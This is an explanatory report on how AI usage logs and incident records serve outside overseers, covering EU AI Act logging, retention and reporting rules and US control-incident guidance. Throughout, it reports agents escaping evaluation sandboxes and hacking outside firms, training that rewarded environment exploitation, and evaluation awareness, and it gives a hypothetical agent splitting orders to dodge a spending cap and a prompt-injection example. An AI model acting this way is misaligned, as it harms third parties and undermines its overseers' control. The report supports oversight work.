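# Usage Logs and Incident Records as Evidence for Outside Overseers of AI

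## What records does an AI system leave, and why would an outsider want them?

Usage logs and incident records are the main evidence that a running AI system leaves behind. A usage log automatically records the system's inputs and outputs, the outside tools it called, the time of each event and the model version. A transcript collects everything from one session, including the messages, the tool calls and any reasoning the model wrote out. Someone writes an incident record after a system has caused harm or broken its limits, describing what happened and as much of the cause as is known. Some organisations also record near misses, events that could easily have become incidents, as airlines have long done.

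A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a bank or a hospital. (In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), "deployer" instead means whoever runs the system and serves it to users, which is often the provider.) An external overseer is a regulator, auditor, court or independent researcher who judges the system from outside the company that runs it.

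Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, complained that governments had built their oversight mostly around tests before release and had hardly any information on how people then used the systems or with what effects. Independent researchers usually have what Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, call black-box access, meaning they can enter inputs and see the outputs. They can test how a system responds to them this way, but they need records to find out how it treated a particular patient on a particular day.

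### One session, three logs

Records matter most for agents, meaning AI systems that not only answer questions but also browse websites, run code or send messages. Suppose a hospital has an agent that orders supplies. The hospital's own software runs the agent and calls a provider's model over the internet for each decision. A clerk asks the agent to repeat last month's order of surgical gloves. The software sends this request to the model, along with the hospital's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to open the supplier's website. The software opens the site and sends the text of the page back to the model. This exchange continues for a dozen rounds until the order is placed. Since last month, however, the supplier has changed its packs from 10 boxes to 100. The agent orders 40 packs, as before, and the hospital receives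 ten times as many gloves as it wanted.

| Who keeps the log | What it can contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | For each call to the model: input, output, time, session identifier, customer account | What the hospital's software did with the output; anything the software cut or rewrote before sending the page on |
| Hospital (deployer) | The clerk's request, the system prompt, each tool call with its arguments and result, the login used, errors | How the provider trained the model, and what changed in the latest update |
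| Supplier's website | The hospital's login, pages opened, the order, time, network address | The clerk's request; the model, its provider and the session; often, whether an agent was there at all |

The provider's row follows the set-up analysed in *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), where the provider hosts only the model and the customer runs everything else. A provider that also supplies the browser can log much more. The hospital's row is a best case, drawn from the list of useful data in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to build logging that captures even the plans an agent rejected, and for deployers to configure it and protect it from tampering, but either can fall short. A company can also scan sessions for abuse as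 they happen and store nothing, as *Visibility into AI Agents* points out. Except where a law such as the EU AI Act requires logs, keeping them is largely a business decision. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for no retention.

None of the three logs records whether "same as last month" meant packs or boxes, or whether the overspend delayed another purchase. Logs can also omit consent. A browsing agent's log may consist of screen snapshots, which need not show that somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) rightly points out that software can record its own activity in far more detail than any human employee would, which arguably makes agents easier to follow than people. But even a perfect transcript does not fully explain a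 model's action, because the reasoning the model writes out does not always match the process that produced the action.

Separate logs are also not linked automatically. If an agent floods a website with requests without logging in, the site's owner can see the traffic but cannot identify the agent's provider or the provider's customer. The provider has the customer's account but cannot quickly find the right session among all those running at the time. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive string, such as an odd reference code, in text the agent will read, then asking the provider to search for it within a narrow time window. This requires the provider's cooperation and does not work for models that people run on their own machines. The problem can also arise within a single organisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several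 agents pass work along, every step may carry valid credentials even though the records no longer link it to the task a human approved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) accordingly recommends that incident records include the tools an agent actually used and the credentials it used them with.

The split was visible in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote that by the time the two companies' teams connected, Hugging Face's staff had stopped the activity on their own servers and begun to reconstruct it. OpenAI's security team had separately found anomalous activity on its side. OpenAI was the company best placed to record the agents' side of the attack, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it did not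 learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

### From usage figures to harm

An overseer might want more than logs of single sessions. Stein and colleagues sort the evidence that appears after a model's release by what it describes. Integration and usage data cover where organisations have built a model into their products and how much they use it, for example the volume of requests by industry or region. The companies that host models usually hold these figures. Application data cover activity inside a particular product, such as the glove-ordering agent, and the product's developer usually holds them. Impact and incident data cover effects on people, such as injuries, discrimination and lost jobs, as well as near misses. These data may come from incident reports, surveys of affected people or employment statistics, and often no AI company has them.

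Each type of record is weak evidence on its own. Usage figures could show that hundreds of hospitals buy supplies through the same model, but not that anything had gone wrong. The application log would contain the order for 40 packs, but the bill would be in the hospital's accounts. Stein and colleagues therefore emphasize linking the data, so that an investigator can trace a reported harm to the session behind it and then find how many other places have the same set-up.

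As of 2026, there were few records to link. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), researchers often have to piece together integration data from surveys and voluntary company reports, application logging follows no common standard, and reporting to incident databases is voluntary. Records are even harder to get for models with openly available weights, because anyone with the hardware can run one and there may be no central log.

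### Why testing before release is not enough

Providers test their models before deployment, which is useful because testers can provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, ideally where it hurts no one. But testers also miss things, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons why. Most tests take place in controlled environments, without the variety of real users. A model can also give different answers to the same input, so a clean result on one attempt is weak evidence about the next.

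The difference in scale between testing and real use makes this worse. A fault that appears once in 100,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of showing up in 1,000 test runs, but it will appear about 100 times in ten million real sessions.

Tests also differ from real use in the tasks and resources they involve. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will, and that real work tends to have vague goals and results that are hard to measure. Most tests also cover one model in isolation, while a deployer may have several working together. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, and this evaluation awareness raises the suspicion that good behaviour in a test is partly a response to the test.

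### Where did it happen?

Logs from real use avoid some of these problems, but not every record of a real-world failure is a record of public use. The two are easy to confuse in the 2026 cases.

Public use means use by customers. One failure in public use came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering to users. Internal use means use by the provider's own staff and systems, often before release, such as when engineers let an unreleased coding agent work on the company's code. There is no customer to complain, so an outsider may never hear about a problem unless the company discloses it. Evaluations and training runs, in which the company is measuring or changing the model, are a separate setting. They are supposed to be sealed off, but several in 2026 were not.

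The Hugging Face break-in came out of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model kept for internal use, and that the research model was the main driver. Anthropic's cases arose because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the evaluation environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic added that the models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse in released products.

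In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. All arose in training or evaluations, and about half reached an outside party. The harm to the outside companies is real, but the records are better evidence of how AI companies run their tests than of what a hospital should expect from the product it buys.

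US agencies now use the term "control incident" for such events. Guidance of 16 October 2026, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, defines it as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. If an attacker caused the behaviour by hiding instructions in text the agent read, the agencies treat the actions as instructed, so the definition does not apply. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its outcome, as an incident or malfunction that leads to one of the grave harms the Act lists. The surplus gloves, like many everyday failures, would probably meet neither definition.

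### Did it happen, how often, and why?

An overseer may use a record to learn whether an event took place, what caused it, or how common such events are. The same record can be excellent for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

One reliable record is enough to establish that something happened, though two from parties who did not coordinate are better. The Hugging Face breach is well established, since both companies confirmed it. The public AI Incident Database lists it as incident 1604, dated 11 July 2026, with the models allegedly involved and links to a dozen reports. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, has its own entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), with a short AI-generated summary. These entries are adequate evidence that the breach occurred, but such databases rely on published reports and generally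 hold no activity logs.

To work out how often incidents happen, an overseer needs the right denominator as well as a count of incidents. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, or about 8%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading this as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and understate the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found four models on the open internet, all in evaluations built by the same partner. Dividing four by 481 million gives a tiny rate, but that rate is a poor measure of risk if most of those sessions gave the model no opportunity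 to reach the internet.

Causes are the hardest to establish. Ezell and colleagues divide them into faults in how developers built the system, the conditions in which it was working, and errors in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, decided or acted. In the glove example, the agent may have overlooked the new pack size, or the hospital's software may have trimmed that line from the page before the model received it. An investigator could tell which happened from the provider's log, which contains the exact text that reached the model, but not from the supplier's.

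Sometimes a session log is not enough to explain an incident. Axios reports that OpenAI, looking into the Hugging Face breach, found a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded after doing so. An outsider with only the transcript of the break-in would not have the training records that contain this evidence. Even full access to the records may not produce a firm answer. OpenAI had all its own records of the GPT-4o update, and its explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

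## What records does the law require companies to keep?

The EU AI Act has explicit rules on AI logs, but companies do not have to follow them until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules cover only high-risk systems, which the Act places under strict controls. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) gives examples such as software that scores credit applications, filters CVs, prices insurance or triages emergency calls. The Act does not mention agents by name, so whether the rules cover an agent depends on its job. They would probably not cover the hospital's glove-ordering agent, but they would cover an agent that sorted the same hospital's emergency calls.

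A system with a listed job can still be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions. Help Net Security points out that this is hard to argue for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before releasing the system, and authorities can ask for the document.

### What a high-risk system must log

Article 12 is mainly a design rule. According to the text on the European Commission's website, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, so notes that staff type up afterwards would not meet this requirement. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system may put health, safety or rights at risk, or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring of the system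 in use. The German blog datenschutz notizen gives an example for each of these three purposes. Logs might show that a hiring system has begun to reject candidates from one area, that a hospital's triage system does worse on busy night shifts, or that a bank's staff approve every credit recommendation without properly assessing it.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The system must log when each use started and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The log need not include faces that matched nobody, so an inspector could use it to study false alarms but not to work out how often the system missed someone on the watchlist.

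For every other high-risk system, the Act names no specific fields, so the provider chooses them. One hiring tool might store the whole CV, the exact text it sent to the model and every score, while another might store only an applicant number, a time and a result. The second log would not be missing any required field, though its provider might struggle to show that it serves the purposes in Article 12. Article 13 also requires the provider to explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

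### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Banks and other financial firms keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. An employer may therefore have very little to keep if its hiring tool runs entirely on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may have nothing to keep if the employer runs the tool on its own machines.

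Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep different records for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. These are the technical documentation, the quality-management system documentation, any decisions by outside certifiers and the declaration that the system conforms to the Act. An inspector can learn from them how the provider designed and tested the system, but not what the system did to a particular applicant.

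Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale under a written plan. The provider must collect and analyse data from deployers or other sources on how the system performs in use, and check that it still complies with the Act. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must keep it for ten years, but Article 72 sets no retention period for the data. The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

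### When the duties start

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law of 8 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

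Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a hiring system first goes on sale in November 2027, the vendor can keep selling it without meeting the logging rules until the design changes significantly. It will therefore matter a lot whether swapping in a newer model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

The amending law could also reduce the duties for embedded systems. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases it can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12, 18 and 19. The law removes machinery from the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including one on keeping logs. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

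Observers disagree about when Article 72 applies, because the postponement covers only part of the Act and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as having applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of certain embedded systems. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting, which is in the same chapter as Article 72. The later dates seem more workable, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet and the exemption for older systems covers nearly the whole Act, including Article 72.

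### General-purpose models

The largest gap concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which come under a separate chapter of the Act. Help Net Security explains that a company that builds a hiring tool on one of these models becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but the underlying model does not become high-risk. Article 12 therefore does not by itself require the model's provider to keep transcripts of chats with the public or of the requests the hiring tool sends. It also would not have required a log of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was evaluating models at the time, not running a system that does one of the jobs the Act lists.

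The toolmaker can try to close this gap by contract. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could cover logs, though the Act does not list them. If one company develops both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office can, with some exceptions, order the company to retain data the office needs to assess compliance, but the order cannot recover transcripts the company has already deleted.

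Providers of general-purpose models can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties for such models. The Code's commitments on serious incidents cover the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report to the authorities within days, giving a timeline of the incident, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. They must then keep all related documentation for at least five years.

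That is a real addition if the provider notices the incident in time. The provider could hardly write down the chain of events without the transcript, so it would have good reason to file the transcript with its account. The five years are little help if the transcript was deleted before anyone knew that it mattered. Under Anthropic's 30-day default in 2025, this could happen a month after the event.

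### A complaint after eight months

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a hiring tool that first went on sale in January 2028, so the logging rules apply to it. The tool sends each CV to a general-purpose model, which returns a score out of 100, and a recruiter then decides. In March 2028 the chain rejects an applicant with a Turkish name. In November she learns that several friends with Turkish names were also rejected, and she complains of ethnic bias.

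By then the toolmaker and the supermarket may both have deleted the logs from March, because the six-month minimum ran out in September. The table compares what an inspector could learn in that case with what they could have learned from detailed logs kept for a year.

| Inspector's question | Logs deleted after six months | Detailed logs kept for a year |
|---|---|---|
| What score did the applicant get? | Unknown, unless the recruiter copied it into the hiring file | The score, the time and the model version |
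| What did the model read? | Unknown, even if the CV survives, since the tool may have shortened it | The exact text, if the toolmaker chose to log it |
| Did the recruiter consider the application? | Only what the recruiter remembers | Who rejected it and how long it was open on the screen |
| Did applicants with Turkish names do worse? | A comparison of applicants since May | A comparison that includes those from March |
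| Why was the score low? | Unknown | Still uncertain, even if the model wrote out its reasons |

The inspector would still have good ways to investigate the first case. The technical documentation should describe how the toolmaker tested for bias. If the CV still exists, the inspector could resubmit it a few hundred times each under a Turkish name and a German one. A consistent difference in scores would be strong evidence that the tool was biased in November.

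It would be weaker evidence about the rejection in March. The toolmaker may have changed the model since then, and Article 18 requires it to keep documents, not old versions of the software. Even when the system hasn't changed, incidents are hard to reproduce because outputs vary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a summary of a May 2026 NIST workshop.

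Six months is only the minimum, and both companies must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. A rejected applicant may need many months to suspect discrimination, so the inspector could reasonably argue that a hiring tool's logs should be kept longer.

### The recruiter's part

Even if the logs survived, they might not show whether the recruiter or the tool made the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and an AI system share a task, because many serious failures come from confusion over who does what. The supermarket might describe its tool as an adviser while its recruiters, with 400 applications to get through, reject everyone who scores below 50. The log would contain every score and click, but no record that the tool had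 in effect taken over the decision.

As a remedy, the paper proposes a minimum list of further things to log. The list includes when authority passes between a person and the system, the role the company gave the system and the role it actually played, when someone was supposed to check the result, any attempts to correct a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates the list with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its chatbot.

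The practical point is persuasive, but the legal one is open to doubt. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verify a result only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to require it for every system. But deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, and it is hard to see how the supermarket could do that without knowing what its recruiters do with the scores.

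More detailed logs would also have drawbacks. They would put recruiters under closer surveillance, and recruiters who know the software times them can leave each application open for a minute before rejecting it.

### Standards for logs

Article 12 leaves most of the content open, so technical standards will matter a great deal. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. Two logging standards were in preparation in 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, contains requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging and human oversight.

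*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how the international and European standards fit together. The international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one connects it to the Act's articles, which creates the presumption. By June 2026 the international text had reached its final draft, but the European text was still at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote.

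Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first harmonised standard for the AI Act has since appeared in the EU's Official Journal, but it concerns quality management under Article 17. A toolmaker designing its logs now can follow the draft logging standards, but these may change, and it has no assurance that an authority will accept the result.

### The duty to delete

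A hiring tool's logs are full of personal data, and a chatbot's may include details of illnesses and family quarrels. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from keeping such data for longer than necessary. The AI Act's amended Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR intact apart from a few special provisions, and Article 19 allows data-protection law to set a different retention period.

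The conflict is mild during the first six months because, as datenschutz notizen argues, a company can cite the Act's minimum to justify keeping logs that contain personal data. After that it needs another reason, such as a pending complaint, but in the supermarket's case nobody had complained by September. A cautious privacy lawyer might well advise deleting logs on the first permitted day, which would make the legal minimum a maximum in practice.

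The conflict is sharpest for evidence of bias. Checking whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data especially tightly. The European Union's amending law lets providers and deployers use this data for bias checks under strict conditions. One condition is that they delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If the toolmaker found and fixed a bias against Turkish names in June, it would have to delete the ethnic data behind that finding months before the applicant complained. The toolmaker could keep a written summary of the results, and would be wise to, but the inspector could no longer check it against the original data.

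These limits may loosen. Arthur Cox reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has agreed its position on a separate proposal to simplify data-protection rules.

### What to preserve after an incident

In the United States, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026), covers much of what Article 12 leaves out. It counts events during development and evaluation as control incidents even when they affect no outside party. Its practices may also suit deployers.

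The guidance also asks companies to keep more than session logs. According to the National Law Review's summary, a company should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), intermediate checkpoints, the environment the agent worked in, network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls. It should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's steps and its written reasoning.

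Investigators with the weights and the environment could rerun the same model in the same situation many times to see how often it misbehaves, which the inspector in the hiring case could not do. Checkpoints would help show when a behavior arose, such as the probing that OpenAI's agents learned during training.

The guidance has no legal force, however, and asks companies to preserve this material "to the extent necessary to investigate the incident". In practice the company decides what is necessary, often while it is still working out what happened. Automatic deletion may be running in the meantime. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to reconcile the guidance with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident.

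The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that the guidance concentrates on the AI company's side. It recommends monitoring the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not the records of the logins, permissions and access tokens that an agent uses to act on other people's systems. Those records often belong to the victim, and the agent does not write them. The executive's firm is in the security business, but the point is a good one because an outsider could use the records to check the AI company's account. NIST is considering updating its general guidance on log management to cover AI systems and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

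*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, calls on policymakers to set binding rules on which data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If the law listed the required data, the choice of what to keep would not be left to the company under investigation, and investigators could expect the same kinds of evidence from every developer. But a long list would be expensive to comply with because checkpoints of a large model take up a lot of storage, and each stored copy would add to the risk of theft. A fixed list could also go out of date quickly.

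As a compromise, developers could keep detailed logs of everything for a limited period, and keep weights, checkpoints and environments only when an incident or near miss makes them necessary. The period would have to be long enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. TechRadar reports three delays from 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in all three cases, but thirty days would have been too short.

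## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

A company can keep complete logs of an incident without showing them to anyone. It has to tell an authority only if a reporting rule applies, and most rules apply only after a grave harm such as a death. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that, by the end of November 2026, no disclosed case of an agent breaking out of its limits had clearly met the reporting threshold in the US state laws.

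The table sets out the main reporting regimes. The one in the last row is voluntary, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses? | Internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No | Only once the system is in service |
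| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities too | No | Disputed |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | One of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another safety agency | Only some deception of the developer | Yes |
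| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Developer of a frontier model | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | As in California | Probably, as in California |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or evaluate agents | A control incident | None for voluntary reports | AI centres at NIST and the NSA | Yes | Yes |

### High-risk systems in Europe

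Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). These authorities also deal with unsafe toys and appliances. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

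Suppose a hospital's emergency-call software ranks a man with chest pain as low priority. The ambulance takes 50 minutes and he dies. The hospital must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. The provider must report as soon as it suspects that its software caused the death, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. The first report can be incomplete, according to *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide for companies. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later analysis.

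The man might have died even if the ambulance had come promptly. Under draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) published in September, a malfunction caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This causal link only has to be more probable than not. It can also be indirect, which matters here because a human dispatcher chose to follow the software's ranking. The provider would therefore have to report if a prompt ambulance would probably have saved the man. The system's log could show the ranking and the delay, but the provider would need a doctor's opinion on whether he would have survived.

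A breach of fundamental rights can be a serious incident even if nobody is physically harmed. A hiring tool that marks down applicants with Turkish names could cause such an incident, since EU law bans ethnic discrimination in employment. But the toolmaker's 15 days to report begin only when it becomes aware of the incident. If an applicant is rejected in March and the first sign of trouble is a complaint in November, a report in late November would be on time.

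These duties probably will not apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027, because of the postponement described in the previous section. The draft guidance also leaves out general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) points out.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days.

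The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms in the Act's definition. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal, the Commission made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

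The five-day category matters because none of the Act's four outcomes mentions computer security. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding.

Some events fit none of the categories. In 2026 OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has shown any measurable harm, and that behaviour without a concrete consequence "has no obvious reporting clock". OpenAI still filed a report with the EU, although EU rules arguably did not require one.

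### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A very capable model trained with less computing power would not be covered. Developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that reporting to this office does not amount to informing the public.

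The text of California Legislature's *SB 53* recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

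A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The law also requires the developer to say whether the incident involved internal use, so models that are not on sale can also be covered.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the state laws as requiring little more than a date and a brief summary in an incident report. An overseer could learn from such a report that something had happened, but probably not why. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement or another suitable agency within 24 hours.

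New York and Illinois will normally require a report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fischer and Presta say that the two states' definitions of a reportable incident are essentially the same as California's, so their authorities will hear about the same small set of events, only sooner.

### What US agencies mean by a control incident

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has a much wider trigger, the control incident, in which an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits, including safeguards meant to keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

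Suppose the hospital caps its glove-ordering agent at €5,000 per order, and the agent splits a €9,000 purchase into two orders to stay under the cap. If nobody told it to do so and the incident counts as significant, this is a control incident. The agencies have left severity scores for future work, so there is no agreed measure of significance yet. If the purchasing software had blocked the second order, the hospital would have had a near miss.

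Now suppose the supplier's website contains hidden text with instructions for purchasing agents to ignore spending caps, and the agent follows them. The hospital overspends by the same amount, but this prompt injection is not a control incident, because under the guidance, directions from "any adversarial source" count as instructions. An incident caused by a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in the model is not a control incident either.

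The exclusion makes sense because the two cases need different remedies. When an agent splits an order on its own initiative, the developer should look for the cause in the agent's training or instructions. When an attacker has misled the agent, the operator also needs to find the attacker and warn other customers of the website. US law already defines attacks on computer systems as incidents in which the system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. If the agencies counted both together, they could not tell whether agents were becoming harder to control or attacks were becoming more frequent.

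An outsider often cannot tell the cases apart. The supplier sees two orders of €4,500 either way. Only the transcript, including the full text of the pages the agent read, could show whether the agent was following hidden instructions. The company that holds the transcript may prefer to blame an attacker.

According to the National Law Review's summary of the reporting practices, a company should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach its final target. The company should share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. After making any reports the law requires, it should voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why.

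The White House's AI task force has separately demanded immediate disclosure, and Singapore has asked for immediate notice. The American demand may influence companies that want the government's goodwill, but neither it nor the guidance is a statute. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Fischer and Presta describe the accord as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported in December that the task force had given companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. An auditor might find an incident that a company had not disclosed, but the company would still have no general legal duty to report it.

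### When the clock starts

The legal deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and it has no deadline for incidents it never notices.

A developer may discover an incident promptly and still report it late. After OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then, according to Fischer and Presta, sent an email to a general public inbox. If the breach had been reportable, a month would have exceeded every fixed deadline in the table. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only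 when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

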